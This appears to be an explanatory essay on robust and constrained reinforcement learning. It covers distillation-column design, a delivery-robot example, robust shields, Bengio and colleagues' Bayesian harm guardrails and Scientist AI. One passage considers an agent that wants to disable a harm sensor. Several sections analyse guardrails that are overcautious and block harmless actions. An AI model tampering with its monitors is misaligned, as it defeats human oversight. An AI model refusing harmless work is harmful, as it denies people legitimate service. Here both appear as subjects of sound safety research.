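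The adjustable cost is never higher than the cost of fixing y in advance, because the planner could always choose the same y for every u. Process engineers call x the here-and-now decisions and y the wait-and-see decisions.

Schwientek and colleagues studied a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Builders have to fix the column's height, its diameter and the size of its heat exchangers, but operators can later adjust the heating and the reflux ratio, which determines how much condensed vapour flows back into the column. The study compared robust designs with and without these adjustments. The table gives normalized costs, and each robust design's operating cost is for its worst scenario.

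| | Designed for the best estimate | Robust, adjustable settings | Robust, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 0.902–1.000 | 0.945–1.052 | 1.253–1.459 |
| Capital cost | 0.339–1.000 | 0.387–0.969 | 0.504–0.740 |
| Reflux ratio | 0.59–0.77 | 0.63–0.83 | 1.27–1.71 |

With fixed settings, the lowest guaranteed operating cost was 39 percent above the lowest cost under the best estimate, compared with 5 percent with adjustable settings. Fixed settings have to keep the products pure in the most difficult scenario, so the column runs at about twice the reflux all the time. The cheapest column that could handle every scenario cost 49 percent more to build than the cheapest best-estimate design if the settings were fixed, and 14 percent more if they were adjustable.

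The figures for adjustable settings assume that the operators learn the scenario exactly and can change the settings at no cost. That is plausible for a column whose feed they can measure, but much less so for a robot that can detect ice only by skidding on it, because it has to decide whether to take the hill before then.

Later corrections also require a design that leaves room for them. Schwientek and colleagues took five columns designed for the best estimate and let the operators readjust them in each of the 28 scenarios. In 7 to 15 of the scenarios, depending on the column, no setting met the requirements for purity and safe operation of the equipment. The adjustable robust columns were about a tenth wider and had larger heat exchangers, so their owner pays partly for the capacity to adjust later. An owner with a limited budget could instead set the highest acceptable price first, then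 look for the largest set of scenarios that a design can handle at that price, as Schwientek and colleagues suggest.

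## What changes when a safety limit must hold in every model?

Most of the losses discussed so far come from protecting the reward against bad models. A planner can also lose reward by staying within a safety limit.

Planners usually describe a task with such a limit as a constrained Markov decision process. Each step produces harm as well as reward, and the planner adds up the two separately. If C(π) is the total harm that policy π causes on average, the problem is

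choose π to maximize V(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the safety limit. One way to solve it is to drop the limit and charge for harm instead, by maximizing

V(π) − λ × [C(π) − d]

This expression is the Lagrangian, and the charge λ is its Lagrange multiplier. If λ is too low, the planner chooses a policy that causes too much harm, so we raise λ until the policy just meets the limit. At that point λ is also the reward the planner would gain per unit of extra permitted harm. If λ is 1,000 points per accident, raising the permitted chance of an accident by 0.001 would gain the planner one point of reward.

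*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the robust version of the problem as finding the policy with the highest certified value among those that meet the safety limit in every plausible model.

### The cost of a margin for error

Suppose the delivery robot works on a crowded pavement for a share x of the day. It earns 10x points and has a probability px of knocking someone down. The operator's best estimate of p is 0.01, and the town's limit on px is also 0.01 per day. By that estimate, the robot can work there all day and earn 10 points.

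Now suppose the estimate could be too low by up to ε. The robot has to meet the limit even if p is 0.01 + ε, so

x = 0.01 / (0.01 + ε)

| Margin for error ε | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible p | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of the day worked | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of an accident if the estimate is right | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

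A margin of one percentage point halves the reward. On the hill, where slips only lose points, raising the slip rate by the same amount lowers the reward by 0.1 points out of 9.9. The effect is larger under a safety limit because the relative error matters, and here the margin doubles the estimate. If the estimate and the limit were both one in a million, a margin of one in 100,000 would cut the robot's working day to an eleventh of its length.

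The multiplier falls as the margin grows. With no margin, tightening the limit by a tenth of a percentage point reduces reward by one point. With a margin of 0.09, it reduces reward by only 0.1 points, because the robot can do less work for each unit of permitted harm. A low multiplier therefore doesn't mean that the limit sacrifices little reward. If the estimate of 0.01 is right, the robot gives up 1,000 points for every accident it avoids, whatever the margin.

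The robot's permitted working time grows slowly, even without accidents. By the rule of three, n full days without an accident put the highest plausible p at about 3/n, so the robot may work n/300 of each day. After an accident-free 30-day trial, it may work a tenth of the day, but it then collects evidence only a tenth as fast. Even if it never has an accident, it needs about 690 more days to qualify for full-time work, compared with 270 if it could run full days on an equally informative test track.

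### When no policy qualifies

A parked robot can also hurt someone, for instance if a pedestrian trips over it. If this background risk is b, the chance of harm is b + px. With p at most 0.02, the robot can work half the day if b is zero and three tenths of the day if b could be 0.004. If b could be 0.01, it can't work at all. If b could be 0.012, even staying parked breaks the limit in some plausible model, so the problem has no solution. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because no penalty for harm can bring the risk below b.

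A lack of data can have the same effect. If the limit is 5 percent and every route uses the same bridge, then by the rule of three no route is acceptable until the robot has crossed the bridge about 60 times without an accident. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a slippery version of the game Pacman. With too few samples, their plausible set was so wide that they could not construct a rule that guaranteed the required safety.

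The operator then has to collect more data, relax the limit or choose the policy with the lowest worst-case harm. The mathematics doesn't determine which to do, so the operator should decide before the robot is on the street.

### Limits relative to a default action

Another response is to limit only the harm that the robot adds. Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of a definition of harm already compares outcomes with a default level. If the default is to stay parked, the limit becomes

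C(π, M) − C(default, M) ≤ d, for all M in the plausible set

Here C(π, M) is the average harm that policy π causes in model M. The background risk b now cancels out, so the robot can work half the day whatever b is. A solution always exists, because the default policy adds no harm relative to itself. But the planner has to compare the two policies in the same model. If it subtracts the default's lowest plausible risk from the other policy's highest, b doesn't cancel and the problem can become infeasible again.

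A relative limit gives poor results if the default is unsafe. Suppose the robot has stalled in the road and can either stay there, which is the default, or drive to the kerb. The operator doesn't know how busy the road is.

| Chance of an accident | Quiet road | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the road | 0% | 10% |
| Drive to the kerb | 3% | 3% |

With a relative limit of 1 percentage point, the robot has to stay in the road, because driving to the kerb would add 3 percentage points of risk if the road is quiet. An absolute limit of 1 percent rules out both actions. Minimising the worst-case harm sends the robot to the kerb, which seems right here. A relative limit therefore needs a default that is acceptably safe in every plausible model, and doing nothing is often not safe enough.

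### Two worst cases at once

The model in which a policy earns the least reward can differ from the one in which it causes the most harm. A robust planner has to prepare for both, even though at most one of them can be true.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives a small example that we can adapt to the robot. Here the safety limit is a minimum of one brake check a day on average. Each morning the depot assigns the robot either a delivery, which earns a point, or a check, and each afternoon the robot chooses between the two. The best estimate is that the depot assigns a check on half of the mornings, but the share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

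A robot that remembers its morning task can do the other one in the afternoon, so it gets exactly one delivery and one check every day, and its certified value is 1. A robot that doesn't remember has to choose a check on 60 percent of afternoons, in case only 40 percent of mornings bring one. That leaves 40 percent of afternoons for deliveries. Its reward is lowest if only 40 percent of mornings bring a delivery, so its certified value is only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. But in that model 60 percent of mornings bring a check, so the robot gets 1.2 checks a day, more than the one it needs.

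In an ordinary robust problem with a rectangular set, a policy that looks only at the current state is good enough. Ganguly and Ghosh show that this is no longer true once there is a safety limit, so they add the remaining requirement to the state. This value is 1 if the robot still needs one check and 0 after the check. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and remaining requirement, it solves a small linear program that maximizes worst-case reward while meeting the requirement in the worst case.

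Their paper, from November 2025, also bounds the data this takes. For S states, A actions and H steps, with a plausible set based on total variation, the number of simulator samples is at most about

S × A × H⁵ / ε²

leaving out constants and logarithms. With high probability, the resulting policy is then within ε of the best certified value and misses the safety requirement by at most ε. By their account, earlier methods needed at least 1/ε⁸ samples, so halving the error took 256 times as much data instead of four times. Their bound for Kullback-Leibler sets also grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the probability of the rarest transition.

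This bound seems to apply to a stricter problem than a limit on the average. Suppose the robot must average half a check a day, and exactly half of its mornings bring one. It already meets the requirement and could make deliveries every afternoon. But after a morning without a check, the algorithm treats half a check as still outstanding and makes the robot do a check instead of a delivery half of the time. The robot therefore loses a quarter of a delivery per day on average. Some operators may prefer this rule despite the lost deliveries, since it doesn't let lucky days make up for unlucky ones.

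Ganguly and Ghosh tested the method on two small problems. In the first, a swimmer moves between six islands, and the last island has both the highest reward and the most danger. Their method settled on its final policy after about 50 iterations, while two competing methods took nearly 500 to come within the limit. All three ended with about the same reward, so remembering the remaining requirement added little reward in this problem. In the second, a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions, their method was at least 15 times as fast as the others but occasionally broke the limit during training. These speeds are hard to interpret because an iteration of their method involves different work from an iteration of the others.

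### When no multiplier gives the right policy

Many methods for constrained problems search for the right multiplier λ and use an ordinary planner to find the policy. They rely on strong duality, which means that the best reward under the limit equals the minimum over λ of the Lagrangian's maximum over policies.

To see why strong duality holds with a single known model, suppose we toss a coin once, at the start, to choose between two policies. Some third policy, which needs no initial coin toss, spends the same average time on each action in each state. Reward and harm depend only on these times, so the third policy has the same average reward and harm as the coin toss. If we plot the reward of every policy against its harm, the upper edge of the plot is therefore concave, and a straight line with the right slope, λ, can touch any point on the edge without crossing it.

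In the robust problem, the worst model depends on the policy. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that, as a result, the set of possible times that policies spend in each state and action may not be convex. The usual proof of strong duality requires convexity, so it no longer applies, but duality could still hold. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) then constructed an example in which duality fails, in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

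In a version of Ma and colleagues' example adapted to the robot, each step on the street earns a point. At any step the robot can request a brake check. If the depot has a free bay, which happens with a probability between 25 and 75 percent, the robot spends the next step there and earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, so the robot can earn at most 2 points in total. Ma and colleagues require 1 step in the depot, which no policy can guarantee, because even a robot that always asks is sure of only 2/9 of a step. The gap of 21/22 they report between the two sides of the duality equation therefore comes from a problem with no solution. But their formulas also give a gap for requirements that the robot can meet, such as 1/9 of a step.

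To guarantee 1/9 of a step, a robot that decides afresh at every step has to request a check 47 percent of the time, in case free bays are rare. Its reward is lowest if free bays are common, and its certified value is 1.700. A robot that tosses one coin at the start, then either always or never requests a check, can also guarantee 1/9 on average. Its certified value is 1.727, exactly the value given by the multiplier method, and no policy that decides afresh at each step can reach it. When the multiplier λ is at its critical value, about 2.45, "always" and "never" score equally and everything in between scores lower. A planner that adjusts λ may therefore jump between a policy that does too little for safety and one that does too much. Ma and colleagues note that such methods might converge despite the gap.

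According to Ma and colleagues, Zhengfei Zhang and coauthors restored strong duality in 2024 by letting the planner draw a policy at random at the start of each round. In the brake-check example, half of the robots would then never have their brakes checked, even though the fleet would meet the requirement on average. Avoiding that seems worth losing 0.027 points.

### Optimizing without a multiplier

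Ma and colleagues' method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, doesn't use a multiplier. In each round, it estimates the current policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case result on every safety limit. If the policy breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm adjusts it only to reduce that breach. If the policy meets the limits but earns clearly less than the best acceptable policy so far, the algorithm adjusts it to earn more. A policy that passes both tests becomes the new best, and its reward becomes the new target.

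More rounds bring the policy closer to the best one, but a possible error of

4ℓc / (1 − γ)²

always remains. Here c is the largest total variation distance between two plausible models, and ℓ measures how strongly a change in the transition probabilities affects where the robot spends its time. With γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, a c of only 0.0025 makes the possible error 100 points, which is everything the task is worth. The tolerance on the safety limits has to include a term of the same size. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the models differ a lot, which is when a robust method is most needed. Ma and colleagues left this term out of their first version and added it after a discussion with readers on the reviewing site OpenReview.

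The experimental results are more favourable, though each is an average of only three runs. In the first experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 4 by 6 squares while avoiding certain blocks. It trains on a grid where every move succeeds, but in the test it slips on 20 percent of moves. A similar method without robustness learned the shortest path, which risks breaking the safety limit when the agent slips. The robust method learned a longer path that stays within the limit. Each extra step lowers the score by 0.1 points, and reaching the goal earns 1 point.

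In the second experiment, a car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, and gravity may be 20 percent stronger than in training. Under stronger gravity, the car broke the limit much less often with the robust method than with the ordinary one. Ma and colleagues chose the radius of the plausible set by hand from five values, and report that larger values made the policy too conservative while smaller ones made it behave like the ordinary method. The method can therefore work with a well-chosen radius, but an operator who can't test the worst case in advance can't choose the radius this way.

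The third experiment used a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use. The robot ran fastest under a robust method that ignored the limit, but it used too much energy. Of the methods that accounted for the limit, the new one earned more reward than one based on multipliers.

### Planning for the worst case only for harm

A planner can require the safety limit to hold in every plausible model but use the best estimate, or the posterior average, to evaluate reward. It chooses from the same set of acceptable policies as a fully robust planner. Because it picks the policy with the highest reward under the best estimate, it gives up no more reward under that estimate than the fully robust planner does.

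A planner that is robust only about harm can score much higher than a fully robust one. In the field shortcut example, the fully robust robot takes the known route for 6 points because it could lose 20 on soft ground. If getting stuck there hurts nobody, the planner that is robust only about harm takes the shortcut, which earns 10 points if the ground is firm and 9.24 on average over the posterior. On the possibly icy hill, where every slip counts as harm, this planner still takes the detour if the limit is 5 percent and ice is in the plausible set. If the road is dry, it gives up 1.9 points, the same as the fully robust planner.

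This approach depends on the designer sorting every outcome correctly into harm or reward. If the designer forgets that a stuck robot might block an ambulance, the planner treats that danger as an ordinary loss of reward, or ignores it. The approach also doesn't restore strong duality, because reward and harm still come from different models. In the brake-check example, if the best estimate is that a bay is free for half of the requests, the single coin toss still has an advantage of 0.011 points, down from 0.027.

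Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built a system of this kind. A learning agent tries to earn as much reward as it can in a simulator of the true environment, while a filter called a shield restricts its actions. To build the shield, they sample each action many times and put a confidence interval around every transition probability. They then compute, for each state, the lowest bound the agent can guarantee on its risk of breaking the safety rule, wherever the true probabilities lie within those intervals.

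The shield also tracks how much risk the agent may still take, and the agent divides this allowance among the situations that might come next. Suppose the robot has an allowance of 5 percent and there is a 20 percent chance of ice tomorrow. It could set aside 2.5 percent for a dry day and 15 percent for an icy one, since 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 15 = 5. If the chance of ice could be as high as 30 percent, the average could reach 6.25 percent and the shield would reject the plan. Because the agent can divide the allowance unevenly, the shield avoids the extra strictness in Ganguly and Ghosh's method. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the problem is finite and the lowest risk is calculated exactly, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe throughout the plausible set.

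They tested the shield on two versions each of three tasks (media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pacman), with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action. Shields built from best estimates alone often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety requirement when there were few or moderately many samples. The robust shields met the requirement wherever there was enough data to construct them. They earned less reward than a shield built from the true probabilities when samples were few, but came close to it as samples increased. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation rule out only violation rates above 18 percent, so the evidence for the shield's safety is mainly the proof.

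The proof holds only if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. Since samples can't rule out an unseen transition, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that they know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

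## What does a Bayesian bound on harm cost in lost reward?

Building a shield like that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires sampling every action many times, including the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues want a guarantee that doesn't depend on such trials. They start with a list of complete world models, update the models' probabilities as data arrive, and block any action that is too dangerous under a sufficiently plausible model.

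When theories are equally credible, the highest estimate of harm among them is a safe upper limit. But real theories differ in credibility, so someone has to choose a probability below which a theory can be ignored. Far-fetched theories will block useful actions if this cutoff is too low, while the true theory may be ignored if it is too high. The paper proves three upper limits on the true probability of harm, each of which treats improbable theories differently.

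### A bound for independent data

The first bound, Proposition 3.3, assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution, that no two models make identical predictions, and that the true model has nonzero prior probability. Under these conditions, the true model's posterior probability approaches 1, so after enough observations it stays higher than any other model's.

To judge an action, we multiply each model's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and call the model with the highest product the cautious model. Once the true model leads the posterior, the cautious model never underestimates the harm. To see why, let the true model have posterior probability p and predict harm with probability h, and let the cautious model have q and g. Then

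p × g ≥ q × g ≥ p × h

The first step holds because p is at least q, and the second because the cautious model has the highest product. Dividing by p gives g ≥ h.

After the five clean crossings of the hill, the products are 0.7 percent for a dry road, 1.2 percent for a wet one and 0.6 percent for ice. The wet road is therefore the cautious model, and the estimate of harm is 4 percent. If the road is icy, that estimate is far too low. The theorem allows this error because it doesn't specify how much data is enough. The next slip would correct it by making ice the cautious model. If the next 18 crossings are clean instead, the dry road becomes the cautious model and the estimate falls to 1 percent.

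This rule can be very strict about actions that are almost perfectly safe. Suppose that crossing an empty car park has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and that the true model has nearly all of the posterior. Another model, with a posterior probability of one in 100,000, predicts certain harm. The product of its posterior probability and its predicted probability of harm is ten times that of the true model, so the guardrail treats the crossing as certain to cause harm. More data will eventually fix this, but the safer the action is, the more data it takes. If the true risk is zero, the true model's product is also zero, and any model that predicts harm and still has some posterior probability will always have a larger product.

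### Bounds for any kind of data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions and because the world changes. The posterior may then never converge on the true model, but Bengio and colleagues show that the true model's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior probability.

Their proof follows the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability, which is large when the data have been misleading. Suppose the road is icy and ice has a prior of 10 percent, so the reciprocal starts at 10. On the next crossing, the robot slips with a probability of 30 percent. A slip would raise the posterior of ice to 62.5 percent and lower the reciprocal to 1.6. A clean crossing would lower the posterior to 7.4 percent and raise the reciprocal to 13.6. The average is

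0.3 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 13.6 = 10

so the reciprocal is expected to stay where it was.

This works for any set of models. Let w be the current posterior probability of the true model, P*(z) the probability that the true model gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability that all the models give to it, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the new reciprocal is m(z) / (w × P*(z)). When we average it over what could happen, we weight each observation by P*(z), which cancels:

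sum over z of P*(z) × m(z) / (w × P*(z)) = [sum over z of m(z)] / w ≤ 1/w

Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Suppose you buy the stock and plan to sell it if its price ever reaches 20 times what you paid. If the chance of that were more than 1 in 20, you would make money on average, which is impossible. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states this in general. For the true model, it means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

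posterior of the true model ≥ δ × its prior, at all times

If the road is icy and δ is 5 percent, the posterior on ice has at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling below 0.5 percent. This could happen if the first ten crossings are clean, which has a probability of 2.8 percent. Bengio and colleagues also show that no general proof can give a tighter bound. In their example, a single misleading observation at the start lowers the true model's posterior to about δ times its prior, and no later observation can distinguish the models.

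The second bound, Proposition 4.3, follows almost at once:

true probability of harm ≤ [highest product of posterior and predicted harm] / (δ × prior of the true model)

This bound is valid for any data but usually too weak to use. On the hill, the highest product is 1.2 percent, and dividing it by 0.005 gives an upper limit of 235 percent.

Proposition 4.5 avoids the division by discarding improbable models. It takes the highest estimate of harm in the plausible set defined by the cutoff α, which includes every model with a posterior of at least α. The cutoff has to be below δ times the true model's prior because there is a limit on how far that model's posterior can fall. For the hill, the proposition gives an upper limit of 30 percent, the slip rate on ice.

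### Where the price enters

The guarantee requires a small α, and a small α lets improbable models block actions. With 1,024 equally likely models and 95 percent confidence, α has to be below

0.05 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00005

A false model can then still block actions until its posterior probability falls below about 0.005 percent. If the true model has most of the posterior probability by that point, the data must be about 20,000 times more likely under the true model than under the false one.

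When the models predict different observations, the data needed to rule one out grow only with the logarithm of 1/α, because each observation multiplies the odds between two models. With a 5 percent limit on harm and an α of 0.005, the robot can't use the hill until ten clean crossings have been recorded, which is enough to remove the ice model from the set. Lowering α to 0.00005 raises this to 23 crossings. Going from 1,024 models to about a million makes α a thousand times smaller but requires only about 70 percent more evidence.

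Until other robots have made those extra crossings, the operator's robot has to take the detour, and it loses reward if the road is dry.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown average rewards. Their version has ten arms and lasts at most 25 steps. Each arm has some of ten possible features, chosen at random and visible to the agent. Each feature is worth either one point or nothing, but the agent doesn't know which. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign these values is a world model, and all are equally likely at the start. The reward from an arm is the total worth of its features plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

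If a reward is above a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average value of the best arm, about 4.1 points. Bengio and colleagues linked danger to reward in this way to model cases where profit conflicts with safety. The agent tends to choose arms with high expected rewards, and a guardrail removes any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. If the guardrail removes all ten arms, the episode also ends.

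The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One used the cautious model from the first bound, another used the highest estimate in the set from the third bound, another used the posterior average, and a "cheating" guardrail used the true model. The cheating guardrail has to obey the same limit as the others, so the difference in reward between it and them shows how much reward is lost by not knowing the true model.

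The set-based guardrail's performance depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, it rarely removed an arm and explosions were frequent. This increased reward up to a point, but at a limit of 10 percent per step, early explosions began to take away more reward than the risky arms added. With α close to 0, the guardrail removed almost every arm even when the limit was loose, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions. The guardrail based on the first bound was about as strict as the set-based one with a low α, though that bound requires independent data and the data in this test are not independent.

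The posterior average caused no explosions when the limit was strict. With looser limits it often caused them, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at a limit of 10 percent, because a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

Working out the first step, when all 1,024 models are still in the set, shows why a low α is so restrictive. The table gives the chance of an explosion for arms with different numbers of features.

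| Number of features | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 0.5% | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Highest in any model | 2% | 13% | 45% | 81% |

With a limit of 10 percent, the posterior average allows arms with up to four features, and more than 99 percent of episodes have at least one such arm. The highest estimate allows only arms with up to two features. About 57 percent of episodes have no such arm, so they end before the agent acts. In the rest, the agent can choose only arms worth at most 1 point on average, while a typical arm is worth 2.5.

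An episode also has only 25 pulls, which is too few for the guardrail to relax. If a false model's prediction is off by one point on every pull, the agent needs about 20 pulls to reduce that model's odds by a factor of 20,000. If the model is wrong about only one feature, the agent needs around 40 pulls, because only about half of the arms have that feature and can reveal the error.

The theorem guarantees that the guardrail avoids underestimating harm with a probability of at least 1 − α × 1,024. That bound is zero or less once α reaches 0.001, so the theorem doesn't support the middling values of α, even though they look like a good compromise. At the first step, an α of 0.1 keeps only ten of the 1,024 tied models, chosen by an arbitrary rule.

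In a separate test without explosions or removals, for larger α, the set's highest estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, for arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio, 2024) describes its small experiments as "toy settings" in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. The most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous, so the loss is probably larger than it would be in tasks where safe actions earn high rewards. But the test is too easy in another respect, because the true model is always among the candidates, and the agent could in principle rule out any model whose predictions differ from the true model's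 by pulling the right arms often enough.

### The problem of overcautiousness

Outside the bandit setting, some false models may agree with the true one about everything the agent has observed. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. They note that however much data the agent gathers, some simple models may still predict harm from harmless actions. They ask whether anyone can limit how much this hampers the agent, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

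Suppose a town opens a new footbridge. In one world model the bridge is safe, and another model is identical except that the bridge collapses under the first robot to cross it. Observations made elsewhere can't distinguish the two, so the second model rules out crossing unless its prior was already low enough.

How low is that? If the true model is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, the collapse model must start out about 20,000 times less likely than the true one. The requirement is harder to meet when the list of models is longer. Consider a prior that favours simplicity by halving a model's probability for every binary digit needed to write it down. If the true model takes k digits, its prior is 2⁻ᵏ, so α must be below δ × 2⁻ᵏ. A rival that adds m digits to the true model has 2⁻ᵐ times its probability, and loses its veto only if

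2⁻ᵐ < δ × 2⁻ᵏ, or m > k + log₂(1/δ)

At 95 percent confidence, log₂(1/δ) is about 4, so a false model can be about twice as long as the true one and still block an action. An invented danger can block an action if its description is no longer than a full description of the real world. Almost any danger that a person could describe in a sentence would meet this condition for almost any action the agent has not tried.

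Raising α would remove many of these models but also some worth keeping. Bengio and colleagues consider two models, one that predicts harm when harm occurs and another that predicts harm when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, no observation can tell them apart. An agent that wants to disable the sensor would be dangerous according to the first model and safe according to the second. If α is small enough, both models stay in the set until the sensor first fails, and the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. Only the prior, not the data, can distinguish this useful warning from the groundless one about the footbridge.

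The bound also depends on the true model being on the list. The online essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that checking whether the list contains an adequate model of an open-ended world is the original safety problem in another form. A designer can make an omission less likely by listing more models, but then each gets less prior probability, α has to fall, and more false models can block an action. Trying to cover a larger range of worlds is therefore likely to lose the agent more reward in the actual one.

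A guardrail can be overcautious even without uncertainty about the world. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) studies filters for language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks a given policy, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and the permissible texts it blocks could be ones nobody would want.

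### Scientist AI

The harm bounds became part of a larger research programme. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to calculate probabilities. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability of various harms before another AI system acted. The action would go ahead only if the estimates were within people's risk tolerance.

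Scientist AI's designers expect it to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. That should reduce the reward lost to calculation errors, since a more accurate system needs a smaller safety margin. But more computing power can't make up for missing evidence, such as whether an untested bridge is safe.

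Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out the guardrail in more detail. They train a predictor to approximate the posterior probability of any statement, given a fixed set of data. The training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so that it has no reason to steer events. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released, and how likely it is if the system abstains. The same check can apply to an action. The comparison uses log-odds, which for a probability p are

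ln( p / (1 − p) )

The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more.

| Chance of harm if the system abstains | Chance of harm if it acts | Added chance | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 9 in a million | 2.30 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point | 0.70 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 percentage points | 0.81 |

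With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the other two, even though the first adds by far the least risk. For small probabilities, the log-odds measure how many times larger the risk becomes, so the guardrail is strictest where the background risk is low. To avoid infinite log-odds, the paper also sets a minimum probability, below which all risks count as equal. If the minimum were 10 in a million, the guardrail would allow the first action too.

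Like the relative limits discussed earlier, this rule doesn't block everything just because the world is already dangerous. It also shares their weakness of assuming that abstaining is the conservative choice, which would be wrong for the robot stalled in the road. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action.

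The new guardrail also removes each plausible model's veto. The predictor estimates the posterior average, which weights each model by its probability. On the hill, that average is 2.5 percent, which is within a limit of 5 percent, so the best-estimate loss of reward falls from 1.9 points to zero. But the robot loses the protection against ice that the veto provided.

An improbable model can block an action when the background risk is low. Let b be the chance of harm if the system abstains, and suppose a model with posterior probability q predicts certain harm if it acts. With a threshold of 1, this model alone blocks the action when q is above about 1.7 × b. If b is one in 10,000, any such model with a posterior above 0.017 percent blocks the action. This cutoff has much the same effect as α in the 2024 paper, but the designer can set it without knowing the prior probability of the true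 model.

The cutoff becomes much lower when the system has to make many decisions. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the increase in log-odds over the whole period of use, because many acceptable answers could together cause harm. They leave open how the increases combine. If the increases simply added up, a total limit of 1 spread evenly over 1,000 answers would allow each an increase of 0.001. With b at one in 10,000, a model with a posterior of only one in ten million could then block an answer if it predicted certain harm. Using the posterior average therefore avoids much of the lost reward for a single decision, but some of that loss returns over a long period.

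The guarantee has changed too. The 2024 bound limits the probability of harm under the true model, provided that model is on the list and α is small enough. The 2026 theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that, according to the posterior, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the total limit if used behind the guardrail. If the data contain no sign of ice and the posterior gives ice almost no probability, a predictor that sends robots over an icy hill can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers and doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data.

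Much of the extra reward that the 2026 guardrail appears to keep therefore comes from its weaker guarantee. The 2024 guardrail gives up reward to protect against models that the data make improbable but don't rule out. The 2026 guardrail averages over models and gives up less reward, but people bear more of the harm if one of those improbable models is true. This may be a good trade for a delivery that can be repeated, but it is harder to defend for a harm that can happen only once, because there is no later chance to correct the mistake.

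The theorem also sets no limit on how often the guardrail may withhold an answer. A system that always abstains adds no risk, so it never counts as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that their system will be useful because its predictor will be accurate, but they say the assumptions behind this argument still need testing. Even a perfectly accurate predictor would give some weight to the model in which the footbridge collapses, so the guardrail might still stop the robot from crossing.

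## Would an agent that respects every plausible model still act?

The reasoning that stops a robot at a new footbridge could stop it at almost anything it has never done before. Some critics conclude that an agent which must be safe in every plausible world model would be paralysed. Their argument has four steps:

1. A guarantee of safety holds only if the plausible set contains the true model.
2. Nobody can foresee everything that might happen in an open-ended world, so a set that reliably contains the true model has to be enormous.
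3. In an enormous set, almost every action with real consequences leads to disaster in some model.
4. A policy that has to be safe in every model avoids all these actions, and so does nothing useful.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. According to Cohen and Hutter, a 2003 study by Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. But that rule is more extreme than planning for the worst plausible model, because it ignores how unlikely an outcome is.

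### Testing the steps

The first step requires more than a guarantee needs. As with Petrik and Russell's fitted sets, it is enough to include one model in which the chosen policy does no better than it would in reality. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, relies on this in a reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her example is a model that gives a temperature only as "less than 50". That claim is inexact, but if it is true, it is enough to prove that a machine that fails at 60 degrees will keep working.

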